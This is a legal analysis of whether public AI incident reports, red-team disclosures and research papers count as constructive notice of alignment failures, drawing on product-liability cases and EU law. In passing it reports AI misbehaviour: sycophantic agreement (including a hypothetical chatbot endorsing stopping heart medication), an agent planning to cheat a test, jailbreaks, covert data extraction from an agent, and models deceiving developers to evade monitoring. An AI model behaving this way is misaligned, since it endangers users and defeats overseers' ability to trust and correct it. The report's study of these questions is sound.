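# Public AI incident reports as constructive notice of alignment failures

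## What legal notice is, and what the public record of AI failures contains

Under the rule of constructive notice, courts treat people and companies as knowing facts they should have learned, whether or not they did. Courts have long applied the rule in cases about land titles, shop floors and manufactured goods. Incident databases, published test results and research papers now form a large public record of what goes wrong with artificial intelligence products. It is an open question whether that record gives developers of similar products notice of the dangers it describes.

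In 2023 and 2024, researchers published papers on a weakness in a common training method. Users tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from those ratings can learn to flatter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses those papers alongside OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users and agreed with them to excess. OpenAI attributed this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one meant to make better use of user feedback.

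Nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff had missed the papers, but suppose that a smaller company had. It trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. A man tells the chatbot that he no longer needs his heart medication, and the chatbot agrees. He stops taking the medication and ends up in hospital. The company did not know that its training method could have this effect, though it would have found the warning in an afternoon of searching. The man's lawyers will argue that the company should be liable for the harm as if it had read the papers.

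### Actual knowledge, inquiry notice and constructive notice

Section 18 of California's Civil Code, as printed in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), divides notice into actual notice, which is express information of a fact, and constructive notice, which the law imputes. Inquiry notice falls between the two, and a spill in a shop illustrates all three.

A shop has actual knowledge of a puddle when a clerk sees it or made it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1012. Knowledge of Employee Imputed to Owner* (2025), one of the state's standard jury instructions, requires jurors to conclude that the owner knew of a hazard if they find that an employee created it in the course of the job.

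Inquiry notice arises, for example, when a customer tells the clerk that the milk refrigerator is dripping. The customer has not reported a puddle, but a reasonable clerk would go and look. Under Section 19 of the same code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a person with actual notice of circumstances that would make a prudent person inquire has constructive notice of whatever the inquiry might have revealed. Lawyers classify inquiry notice differently, and FindLaw's legal dictionary treats it as a form of actual notice. Under either label, some information has to reach the company first.

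An owner can have constructive notice of a hazard that nobody saw or reported. In the California Supreme Court case *Ortega v. Kmart Corp* (2001), a shopper slipped on milk and injured his knee. He could not show how long the milk had been there. The former store manager testified that an employee usually walked the aisle every 15 to 30 minutes, but the store kept no inspection records, and he admitted that the milk could have been on the floor for two hours. The jury awarded the shopper $47,200. The court held that if an owner fails to inspect within a reasonable time, jurors may infer that the hazard existed long enough for a careful owner to find it.

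The court also said that a store owner is not an insurer of its customers' safety, and that an owner who inspects reasonably has breached no duty even if somebody falls. Earlier accidents can help prove notice, but only if they happened under substantially the same circumstances, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1011. Constructive Notice Regarding Dangerous Conditions on Property* (2024).

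Section 19 does little to help the injured man, because the chatbot company had heard nothing and so knew of no circumstance that should have made it ask. His better argument is the one from *Ortega*, that a business with a duty to look cannot excuse itself by not having looked. A shop's duty to inspect its own floor is well established, but it is much less clear that a developer has a duty to search for other people's reports about AI systems. Most of the disagreement over public AI reports is about whether developers have that duty.

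### Where notice matters in a claim

Most claims that depend on notice are negligence claims, in which the plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damages. Notice is relevant to foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable party in the defendant's place would have anticipated this kind of harm. It is also relevant to breach, because the precautions that reasonable care requires depend on the risks the defendant knew or should have known about. A published account of the same failure is evidence on both points, but the plaintiff must still show that the developer had time to act and that acting would have prevented the injury.

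Public reports most closely fit the legal wording on failure to warn. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), the plaintiff must prove that the manufacturer "knew or reasonably should have known" of the danger, including danger from foreseeable misuse. The model jury charge from New Jersey Courts goes further and requires a manufacturer to keep reasonably familiar with reliable information that is generally available. It also includes a version of the state-of-the-art defence, under which a manufacturer had no duty to warn of a danger if it proves that the danger was not knowable at the time of manufacture or sale. A paper published before the sale makes that defence harder to sustain if jurors regard the paper as reliable.

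Constructive notice is less useful in claims over a failure to recall or repair a product. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025) includes the usual "should have known" element, but also requires that the defendant became aware of the defect after selling the product. On its face, this second element requires actual knowledge by people at the company, so a report that none of them read would not satisfy it.

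Punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, require still more proof. California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and defines malice as either an intent to injure or a willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. Constructive notice alone will therefore rarely support punitive damages, because a defendant who never saw a paper is unlikely to have consciously disregarded it. An internal email discussing the paper might support them, because it would be evidence that the defendant knew about the paper.

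Notice matters less under strict liability, where a maker is liable for a defective product however careful it was. If a unit leaves the factory with a manufacturing defect, the maker's ignorance is no defence. The injury must still come from a reasonably foreseeable use, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability*. Knowledge also matters when the alleged defect is a missing warning. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) requires that the risk was known, or was knowable in light of scientific knowledge "generally accepted in the scientific community" at the time. This standard is hard to meet in a field where a failure may appear in a single paper months before anyone else reproduces it.

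### Alignment failures, jailbreaks and reward hacking

The public record covers many kinds of harm, from car crashes to voice-cloning scams. This report focuses on alignment failures, in which an AI system's behaviour departs from what its developer or user intended for reasons other than a lack of ability. An example is a chatbot that can recognise a dangerous plan but praises it anyway because praise earned good ratings in training. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong because it cannot do arithmetic would not count.

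A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a crime. Because someone deliberately defeated the safeguards, the outcome of a lawsuit over a jailbreak is likely to depend on whether the developer should have foreseen that misuse.

Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well on its task or training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, planned to cheat on the test. The evidence was in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Nobody outside the company could have detected the plan from the score, and nobody was hurt. Both facts affect where such a failure appears in the public record.

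### Incident databases

An incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Three are in wide use, and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts about 9,000 distinct incidents across them as of September 2026.

The AI Incident Database has the most explicit editorial rules. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article or court filing, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) instruct editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one adequate source. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

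The checking is careful, but few people do it. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, and credits Atherton with submitting 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for "Anonymous", the next entry on the list. The editors record public allegations without trying to establish who is right, and use words like "reportedly" where the facts are in dispute. Their guide states that an incident title is not a finding of legal liability or technical causation. It also warns editors against hindsight bias, the habit of treating a later recall or verdict as proof that the risk was obvious all along, and jurors weighing an old database entry would need the same warning.

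AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, has a wider scope. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. Its definition of an incident takes in events that only potentially cause harm, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note, and it accepts controversies as well. Submitters fill in 

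People submit reports to the repository through *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, giving their real names, an account of what happened and links to trusted coverage. Reviewers check each submission against the repository's user guide.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, tested both databases by submitting an incident to each. Reporting to both was voluntary and carried no incentive. Only six data fields matched across the two, and neither had enough detail to identify causes.

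The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software for the work that editors do at the other two. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that starts from a news service covering more than 150,000 articles. Language models pick out events that involve AI harm, or a plausible risk of it, and write the titles and summaries. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. The software adds new articles to an event for up to four days, and later coverage will probably become a separate event. A correction or court ruling published months later may therefore never appear in the original entry. The OECD is still developing a process for public submissions.

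All three databases contain little of the information an engineer would most want. They rely on public sources, which seldom include an agent's activity logs or chain of thought, as Ezell and colleagues observe. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a proposal for a more specialised catalogue, compares the existing ones and finds no explicit fields for how an agent failed in either AIAAIC or the OECD monitor, and only optional, partial ones in the AI Incident Database. The companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings.

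Some incident reports never reach the public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the California definition can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one has been harmed yet. Such a report shows that the company filing it had actual knowledge, but it gives competitors no notice if they cannot read it.

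### Red-team disclosures, system cards and research papers

A red-team disclosure is a published account of failures that people found by trying to make a system misbehave. The testers may work for the developer, a security firm or a university. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which an outside team found that it could extract sensitive information from Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent without the user's knowledge. Outside testers commonly tell the developer before they publish, which gives the developer actual knowledge of the failure. They also tend to leave out details that would let a reader repeat the attack. This is sensible for safety, but it makes it harder for another company to tell whether its own product has the same flaw.

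Developers publish their own findings in system cards, reports on a model's tests, abilities and known faults that usually appear when the model does. The developer chooses what to include. Outside evaluators sometimes contribute a section, but no independent body has to approve the whole card, and a card written at release cannot describe failures that emerge later. There are also gaps in subject matter. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a comparison of recorded incidents with model cards, which are similar documents. It found that developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. A system card is strong evidence of actual knowledge on the part of the company that wrote it, so constructive notice matters only when the plaintiff is suing someone else.

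Research papers come from universities, independent institutes and AI companies. Journals and conferences send them to other researchers for review, though authors often post a paper online months before any reviewer sees it. Reviewers judge the method and reasoning but do not usually rerun the experiments. A typical paper reports how often a failure occurred in a particular test of particular models. It may contain little information about whether the failure has injured anyone or would still occur with the extra safeguards around a commercial product.

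Few of these findings appear in the incident databases. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack is an "issue", not an incident, and test failures with no consequences outside the laboratory are presumed not to be incidents. When eDiscovery Today, a legal technology blog, searched the AI Incident Database in 2026, only 403 of 6,330 results were issue reports. The chatbot company could have read every incident entry without finding the papers on flattery.

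### The question and the positions on it

The dispute is whether courts should treat a developer as knowing what it could have learned from these public sources. Supporters of constructive notice argue that a company selling a product to the public ought to keep up with published evidence of the product's dangers. Opponents argue that the record is too large, too uneven and too loosely verified for courts to presume that a developer knows what is in it. Proponents of graded notice would make a report's legal effect depend on its quality, so that a weak report creates only a duty to investigate and a strong one counts as full knowledge.

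## How courts already impute knowledge to makers of products

American courts already hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. Experts keep up with research, so courts can treat a manufacturer as knowing about findings that nobody at the company has read. Courts developed this rule in cases about asbestos, drugs and medical implants. They also limited it in ways that would matter a great deal to a developer accused of ignoring a paper on AI failures.

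### The expert standard

One of the clearest statements of the rule is in the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), a federal appeal decided under Texas law. Clarence Borel installed insulation containing asbestos from 1936 to 1969. He testified that he blew dust from his nostrils by the handful, and that he and his fellow workers believed it dissolved in their lungs. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 1969 and later with mesothelioma, a cancer. He died before the trial. No manufacturer had warned insulation workers of the danger during his career, and none had tested its product's effects on them.

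The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to workers like Borel until about 1968, but the published evidence was much older. A case of asbestosis in an English textile worker was reported in 1924, and cases in American insulation workers had been reported by 1934. One expert witness testified to "dozens and dozens" of articles from before 1935, and the manufacturers' own expert agreed that the danger was common knowledge in the 1930s.

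The best study for the defence was a 1945 survey of shipyard insulation workers, which found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had spent less than ten years in the trade, and the disease usually takes at least ten years to appear. Even that survey recommended ventilation and respirators.

The court held that a manufacturer must keep abreast of scientific discoveries and "is presumed to know what is imparted thereby". It must also test its product as thoroughly as the danger warrants, and it may not wait for others to report problems. The court upheld the verdict for Borel's widow because jurors were entitled to find that the danger had been foreseeable. It did not rule that every published warning amounts to notice. The jurors had decades of research with mostly consistent findings, while research on AI failures is much younger.

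The research was also fairly new in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor and pharmacist, repeatedly gave her Declomycin, a tetracycline antibiotic, between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, and her teeth turned gray. Researchers had reported since 1956 that tetracycline built up in the teeth and bones of laboratory animals. A 1959 article reported dark tooth stains in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses.

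Feldman's expert thought that the drug company should have started investigating in 1956. The company's expert answered that the early human evidence came only from cystic fibrosis patients on massive doses. He added that Declomycin had reached the market in 1959, and that permanent teeth developing that year would have taken another two and a half years to come through.

The jury found for the company, but the court ordered a new trial, mainly because the company had actual knowledge for part of the period. In November 1962 it had written to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to propose a warning about tooth discoloration for all its tetracyclines, but it kept selling Declomycin without that warning until December 1963.

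The court also defined constructive knowledge for the retrial as information that was reasonably available or obtainable and that should have prompted a prudent person to act. Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers would be enough to require a warning, so the information need not come from scientists. It also need not be conclusive. The court cited an earlier case in which two leading researchers' preliminary findings on the danger of smoking while taking birth-control pills had supported a verdict against the manufacturer.

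Two other parts of the ruling would help someone suing an AI developer. In strict liability cases about warnings, the court gave the manufacturer the burden of proving that the information was not reasonably available or obtainable. The court reasoned that the manufacturer knows the technical field better than the person it injured. It also wrote that a manufacturer may be required "affirmatively to seek out information" about the public's use of its product. This is close to a duty to search, but the court tied it to fields that affect public health. A chatbot that discusses heart medication may fall within such a field, but a coding assistant probably does not.

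### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer may argue that even a thorough search would have found nothing. The New Jersey Supreme Court had rejected this state-of-the-art defence two years before Feldman's appeal, in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), which combined six suits by asbestos workers and their families. The manufacturers said that American doctors did not recognise the danger of asbestos insulation until the 1960s. The court assumed for the appeal that this was true, but still struck out the defence. It reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, and that these products were unsafe whether or not anyone could have known it.

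The court thought that manufacturers could insure against such injuries and pass the cost on in their prices, which was fairer than leaving it with the victims. It also doubted that jurors could work out what scientists might have discovered in a given year. Each side would have to hire experts in the history of science to speculate about it.

The court's argument about research incentives applies well to AI. An industry's knowledge of its products depends partly on how much it spends on safety research. If ignorance is a defence, a company benefits from not doing that research. AI developers carry out many of the tests on their own models, so they have considerable influence over what is known about them.

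Under this approach, a plaintiff would not need constructive notice and could win without finding any papers or incident reports, because the court imputed knowledge to the maker as a matter of law. A footnote in *Beshada* calls this a legal fiction.

In Feldman's case, the same court confined the ruling to the circumstances in which it arose, reasoning that a warning about an unknowable danger does not inform anyone. The court did not overrule the decision, and New Jersey Courts still cited it in a 2020 case summary.

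In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is liable for failing to warn of a danger only if it had actual or constructive knowledge of that danger. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the manufacturer would become the insurer of everyone who used its product. Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, said he became ill because he had worked near people who were installing and removing asbestos insulation. The trial judge refused to let the manufacturers present evidence of what scientists had known at the time, and then barred Anderson from arguing that the manufacturers should have warned him. The Supreme Court held that both the evidence and the argument belonged in the case and sent it back for a new trial.

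The court measured constructive knowledge by the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge" of the time. It also explained that, under negligence law, a manufacturer might reasonably decide not to warn if its own tests contradict what other scientists have found. Under strict liability, it must still warn of a danger that the scientific community already knows about. An AI developer that tried and failed to reproduce a published failure would therefore have a stronger defense against a negligence claim than against a strict liability claim.

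Justice Mosk, who wrote separately, thought that this distinction often made little difference in practice, because both kinds of claim require actual or constructive knowledge. He would also have excluded state-of-the-art evidence, which shows what the rest of the field believed, whenever the plaintiff could prove that the manufacturer actually knew of the danger.

By the late 1990s, Massachusetts was one of only four states that still held manufacturers responsible for failing to warn of unknowable dangers. Its Supreme Judicial Court abandoned the rule in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. The court said the law is meant to bring about conduct people are capable of, and nobody can warn of an unknowable risk. Massachusetts manufacturers now have to warn of dangers that were reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing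 would have revealed. The court again used an expert's knowledge as the standard.

Because of the reference to testing, a manufacturer cannot rely on the absence of published papers alone. If a reasonable test would have exposed the danger, the law treats the company as knowing the result. But the court also agreed with the defendants that a failure to test is not a separate ground for liability, citing an earlier decision that such a failure is irrelevant unless the plaintiff shows that the test would have produced useful information. A person harmed by a chatbot would therefore need to show both that the company did not hire a competent red team and what one would have found.

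### Research that is too thin or too indirect

Published research does not always make a danger knowable. The leading example is *Rosa v. Taser International* (2012), which the Ninth Circuit decided under California law. In August 2004, police officers in Del Rey Oaks repeatedly shocked Michael Rosa with M26 Tasers. He stopped breathing soon after they handcuffed him and died that night.

The doctor who performed the autopsy blamed Rosa's death on methamphetamine and listed the Taser and the arrest as contributing conditions. The death was later linked to metabolic acidosis, in which lactic acid builds up faster than the body can clear it and makes cardiac arrest more likely. Rosa's family argued that the manufacturer should have warned that repeated shocks could cause fatal acidosis. The strict liability claim depended on what the company could have known in December 2003, when it distributed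 the weapon.

The court accepted the expert standard and said that a manufacturer cannot escape liability by failing to read the scientific literature. It then examined the four studies on which the family mainly relied:

- A 1966 study found that acidosis made a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. It did not deal with electronic weapons, and its authors cautioned against applying the results to people.
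- A 1999 study described five cases of cardiac arrest in people whom police had restrained. None involved an electronic weapon, and the researchers had a lactate measurement for only one of the five.
- A 2001 article in *The Lancet* suggested that electronic weapons might contribute to deaths in custody by affecting the body's acid balance. The authors had not tested the idea, and they wrote that there was not enough information to connect the weapons with the deaths.
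- A 1999 report for the Department of Defense also raised the possibility that acidosis caused deaths after Taser use. It relied on a small data set and did not become public until after Rosa's death.

The court concluded that no reasonable jury could find from these studies that the danger was more than speculative, and it upheld judgment for the company without a trial. It also doubted that an unpublished document could ever count as generally accepted knowledge. A stronger study was first presented at a conference a few months after Rosa died. The family also cited the company's own 2009 warning about acidosis, but the court refused to consider it because the federal rules of evidence do not allow a later safety measure to prove what a company could have known earlier.

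The family needed to connect the weapon to acidosis and acidosis to death. They had some evidence that acidosis could cause death, but only conjecture that the weapon could cause acidosis. The man who stopped taking his heart medication is in a better position, because the papers on flattery examined the training method that the chatbot company used and reported results. His weaker link is between flattery and physical injury. A court that followed the Ninth Circuit might ask whether anyone had shown that chatbots endorse dangerous medical decisions, or whether researchers had only speculated that they might.

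The court relied on an earlier California case, *Finn v. G.D. Searle & Co.* (1984). A child developed optic nerve damage after taking the drug diodoquin. His parents found a 1966 report of the same injury in another child who had taken diodoquin, and a 1971 report about a chemically related drug. The California Supreme Court said that a single isolated report of a possible link may not require a warning, because people would stop paying attention to the warnings that mattered if manufacturers passed on every hint of danger. The same objection applies to a single entry in an AI incident database, especially one based on a single news story.

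The company in Rosa's case had learned of the Defense Department report before he died. The court held that the company still had no duty to send out a new warning, because the report contained only an untested hypothesis. A plaintiff therefore has to show both that the company had actual or imputed knowledge of a document and that the document would have led a reasonable company to act.

It is hard to say exactly how much evidence is enough. Preliminary findings on the birth-control pill supported a verdict, but an untested theory in *The Lancet*, a respected medical journal, did not. That difference in evidence may explain the outcomes, though the cases also arose under different states' laws. Most AI safety papers report experimental results, so they should usually count for more than an untested theory. A developer could still argue that a single paper is an isolated report until someone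 reproduces its results.

### Earlier incidents as evidence

Plaintiffs often want to tell jurors that the same thing has happened to other people. They must first show substantial similarity, meaning that the earlier incident resembles the present one closely enough to be useful as evidence. An incident with a different cause could mislead the jury and waste its time.

The implant case shows how a judge can apply the test. Florence Vassallo received her implants in 1977. In 1993 surgeons removed them and found that one had ruptured and the other had pinholes. Heyer-Schulte, the manufacturer at the time, received 129 complaints about ruptured gel implants in 1976, the year it made Vassallo's. The plaintiffs gave the jury complaints sorted by year, type of implant and type of problem, such as a rupture or a reaction in the surrounding tissue.

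Some of the complaints concerned a different implant, which contained saline as well as gel. The judge let the jurors see these complaints because both implants had a shell made of the same silicone, but she told them to consider the complaints only as notice of problems with the shell. The products did not have to be identical, because they shared the part that had failed. When two AI models fail in the same way, the shared part is much harder to identify.

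The purpose of the evidence also affects how similar the incidents must be. Courts require a close match when a plaintiff uses earlier incidents to prove that a product was defective or caused an injury. Many American courts relax the test when the plaintiff only wants to prove notice, and ask whether the earlier incident should have alerted the manufacturer to the danger. A company that hears of a fire in one of its heaters has reason to check a related model, even if the fire turns out to have had some other cause. The Massachusetts court did not discuss a looser test, and it described the admitted complaints as involving "substantially similar defects and consequences".

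The rule against hearsay presents a separate problem. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party uses to prove that the statement is true. A doctor's letter about a ruptured implant is hearsay if the plaintiff uses it to prove that the implant ruptured, but not if she uses it only to prove that the manufacturer received a warning, because the letter would have been a warning even if the doctor was mistaken. The judge in *Vassallo* told the jury that the complaints were "not admitted for the truth of what the ..." and that jurors could consider them only as evidence of what the company was being told.

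Vassallo still had to prove the rupture and her injuries by other means, and she did so with her surgeon's findings and expert witnesses. The experts disputed whether silicone could cause the immune disease she said she had, and the court acknowledged that no epidemiological study had definitively established the link. Despite that uncertainty, the complaints showed that people had warned the company about ruptures.

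This rule could make AI incident databases more useful in court than their editors' disclaimers suggest. An entry that records an allegation without deciding whether it is true may still be evidence of notice. But doctors and patients sent their complaints directly to Heyer-Schulte, while a database entry may never have reached the developer. If no one at the company read the entry, it is not evidence of what the company was told, and the plaintiff would first have to persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have looked for it.

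The date of a report also matters. The judge excluded scientific literature from after 1977 because it had no bearing on what the company knew when Vassallo received her implants. But the judge admitted later complaints, partly because the company had a continuing duty to warn.

### Dangers discovered after the sale

A manufacturer's duty to warn can continue after it sells the product. The Ninth Circuit explained that, in California, a manufacturer can be negligent if it learns of a danger after distributing a product and fails to warn of it. In Massachusetts, the duty to warn of risks discovered after the sale extends at least to purchasers.

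New Jersey's rule is the most useful to a plaintiff who relies on public reports. The state's Supreme Court has said that either actual or constructive knowledge acquired after the sale may oblige a manufacturer to take reasonable steps to notify people. A paper published after a product's release could therefore create a duty to warn even if nobody at the company had read it.

Feldman's father had received free samples of Declomycin from the company's representative. The court said the company had to warn doctors like him, including those who might still have the drug on their shelves, as soon as reasonably feasible. It rejected the argument that the company had to wait for FDA approval, because the regulations did not prevent a manufacturer from adding a warning immediately. An AI developer could expect a similar answer if it said it had been waiting for guidance from a regulator that had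 no power to stop it from acting.

A company can warn the users of an online chatbot more easily than a drug or implant maker can warn patients. Heyer-Schulte wrote to doctors in August 1976 about the effects of leaking silicone and had to rely on them to tell their patients. A company that runs its own chatbot can show every user a warning the next time they log in, or change the model itself, so a long delay is harder to excuse. A model that people have downloaded to their own computers is more difficult to recall, since the developer may not know who they are.

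### The European test of accessible knowledge

Europe's 1985 Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, so a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the producer was at fault. The producer can escape liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect when it put the product into circulation. European lawyers usually call this the development risks defence.

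The European Commission sued the United Kingdom over its version of the defence, which referred to what a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered. The Commission thought this let producers rely on what was normal in their industry. It lost in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), where the European Court of Justice did not find an infringement, according to a summary of the ruling, *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)*. But the court interpreted the defence strictly. A producer is judged against the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced research, and cannot rely on its own ignorance or its industry's habits.

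But the court added that the knowledge must have been "accessible" when the product went into circulation. Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* recounts an example from the opinion of the Advocate General, the court's independent legal adviser. A study from an American university in an international English-language journal would be accessible, but similar research by an academic in Manchuria might not be if it appeared in Chinese in a local journal that did not circulate outside the region.

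Most AI research would pass this test easily, because it is in English and free to read online. Even the Manchurian study might pass now. Digital search was in its infancy in 1997, as Hogan Lovells points out, but a company can now find a foreign paper in seconds and have software translate it. It is harder to say whether a public report counts as accessible when it is hard to find among thousands of others.

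Scientific agreement also matters less under the European test. The Advocate General thought that even one isolated scientific opinion could defeat the defence, provided that it was accessible. In California, a single isolated report may not create a duty to warn. One credible paper would therefore probably weaken a developer's defence more in Europe, although the comparison is not exact because a European claimant must still prove that the product was defective.

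An English case about infected blood shows how limited the defence is once a danger is known. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C judgment* reports that both sides agreed to judge the producers by the most advanced knowledge anyone had, as long as it was accessible. The producers knew that some blood carried hepatitis C but could not tell which, and the court held that this did not excuse them. According to the newsletter Litigation Letter, a producer that knows or should know of a defect "continues to produce at his own risk". Courts might apply the same reasoning to a chatbot developer that knew models like its own sometimes encouraged self-harm but could not predict in which conversations.

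The new Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and it keeps the development risks defence but changes the timing. The manufacturer must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product reached the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. The preamble again refers to the most advanced accessible knowledge, not to what the particular company knew. Member states may depart from the defence in some circumstances.

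A company that can still update its software may keep control of it for years. A paper published a year after a chatbot's launch could then defeat the defence, although it would have come too late under the 1985 directive.

The table lists the kinds of information that came up in these cases. The American answers depend on state law.

| Source of information | Have courts treated it as notice? | On what condition? |
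|---|---|---|
| Established scientific literature | Yes | The research identified the danger before the sale, as in the asbestos case before the Fifth Circuit. |
| Preliminary research findings | Sometimes | The findings supported a reasonable inference of danger, under the New Jersey Supreme Court's approach. |
| A single case report or an untested hypothesis | Usually not in California | The Ninth Circuit required more than speculation, even where the company knew of the report. |
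| An unpublished study | Doubtful | The Ninth Circuit doubted that it could count as generally accepted knowledge. |
| Complaints sent to the manufacturer | Yes | The complaints in *Vassallo* described similar problems, and the jury could use them only as evidence of notice. |
| Results of tests that the manufacturer did not run | Yes | Reasonable testing before the sale would have revealed the danger. |
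| Research published only in a local journal | Probably not in the EU | The research was not accessible to the producer. |

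## The case that public reports should count as notice

Courts already hold makers of asbestos, drugs and implants to the knowledge of an expert. Supporters of constructive notice want the same rule for AI developers. The scholars whose work helps them most wrote about foreseeability and safety testing, not about incident databases, but their claims combine into one argument:

1. Developers choose to build systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, because those systems perform better.
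2. A developer can foresee a category of harm without foreseeing the exact events that will lead to it, and negligence law usually requires no more than that.
3. Public reports describe many of these categories before anyone is injured, and a competent developer can find the reports at a reasonable cost.
4. Users cannot predict how a model will fail or test it as thoroughly as its developer can.
5. If developers are responsible only for what they actually know, they save money by not looking.
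6. Courts should therefore treat developers as knowing about the categories of failure that public reports describe.

Whether developers can find the relevant reports depends on the quality of the databases and on how far a finding about one model applies to another. The other premises depend on how engineers build models, what courts have held and how companies respond to the threat of lawsuits.

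### Unpredictability as a design choice

A developer facing a lawsuit may say that nobody could have predicted what its model did. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that this should not excuse the developer, because the unpredictability results from the developer's own "abstraction choices". He takes the idea from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and two co-authors, who illustrate it with a coffee machine. The engineer specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and by drawing the boundary there, leaves the source of the water outside the problem.

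In Abungu's view, AI developers make a similar choice when they use a huge neural network for its accuracy, even though nobody can fully explain its answers. They also do so when they use reinforcement learning, specifying a reward and letting the model find its own ways to earn it. The chatbot company did much the same when it trained its model on users' ratings.

Abungu considers the objection that companies are spending heavily on research to make their models easier to understand, and replies that they treat this research as secondary to performance. He also considers the objection that the whole industry builds models this way, and answers that courts have often found an industry's customs careless.

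He has more trouble answering the objection that opacity comes with the technology. He suggests alternatives such as decision trees and rule-based systems, but he accepts that these are often less accurate, and no company could build a modern general-purpose chatbot from them. A company could only choose whether to sell a product that nobody could fully predict. Even so, a company that knows its product will behave in unexpected ways has good reason to find out how similar products have done so.

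### Foreseeing the category of harm

Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi to show how courts think about categories of harm. Two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both are equally negligent, because they exposed other people to the same range of foreseeable dangers. When deciding whether a driver breached the duty of care, most state courts do not ask whether the driver could have foreseen the exact injury.

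Other scholars would apply similar reasoning to AI. As Abungu reports, Gabriel Weil thinks developers should be liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Weil would apply this test when jurors decide proximate cause, which is whether the injury is too remote from the careless act. Maarten Herbosch argues that negligence law can handle AI as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

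Abungu would make his main change earlier, at the duty stage. Judges decide whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, while jurors usually decide breach and proximate cause. A judge who thinks the harm was unforeseeable can therefore end the case before a jury hears it. States handle this differently, and Abungu's proposal depends on the state's approach:

| How judges decide whether there was a duty | Example | Abungu's proposal |
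|---|---|---|
| They in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable. | Oregon | No change |
| They presume a duty but can reject it for policy reasons. | Iowa | Judges could reject the duty only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. |
| They examine the facts of the particular case. | New York | Judges would treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. |

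Abungu's main example is a hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that no one could have anticipated this particular error, and might win without a trial. Under his rule, the judge would ask only whether the case involved a personal injury from one of the three causes. The jury would then decide whether the developer had been careful.

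The proposal covers only agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision. A chatbot that answers a question about heart medication probably falls outside it, although Abungu's reasoning about design choices applies equally to such a chatbot.

Public reports would matter little at the duty stage under this scheme, because the judge would already accept that the harm was foreseeable. They would matter more at the breach stage, where most AI cases may be contested. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions, and a public report of the same failure could help a jury decide whether they had.

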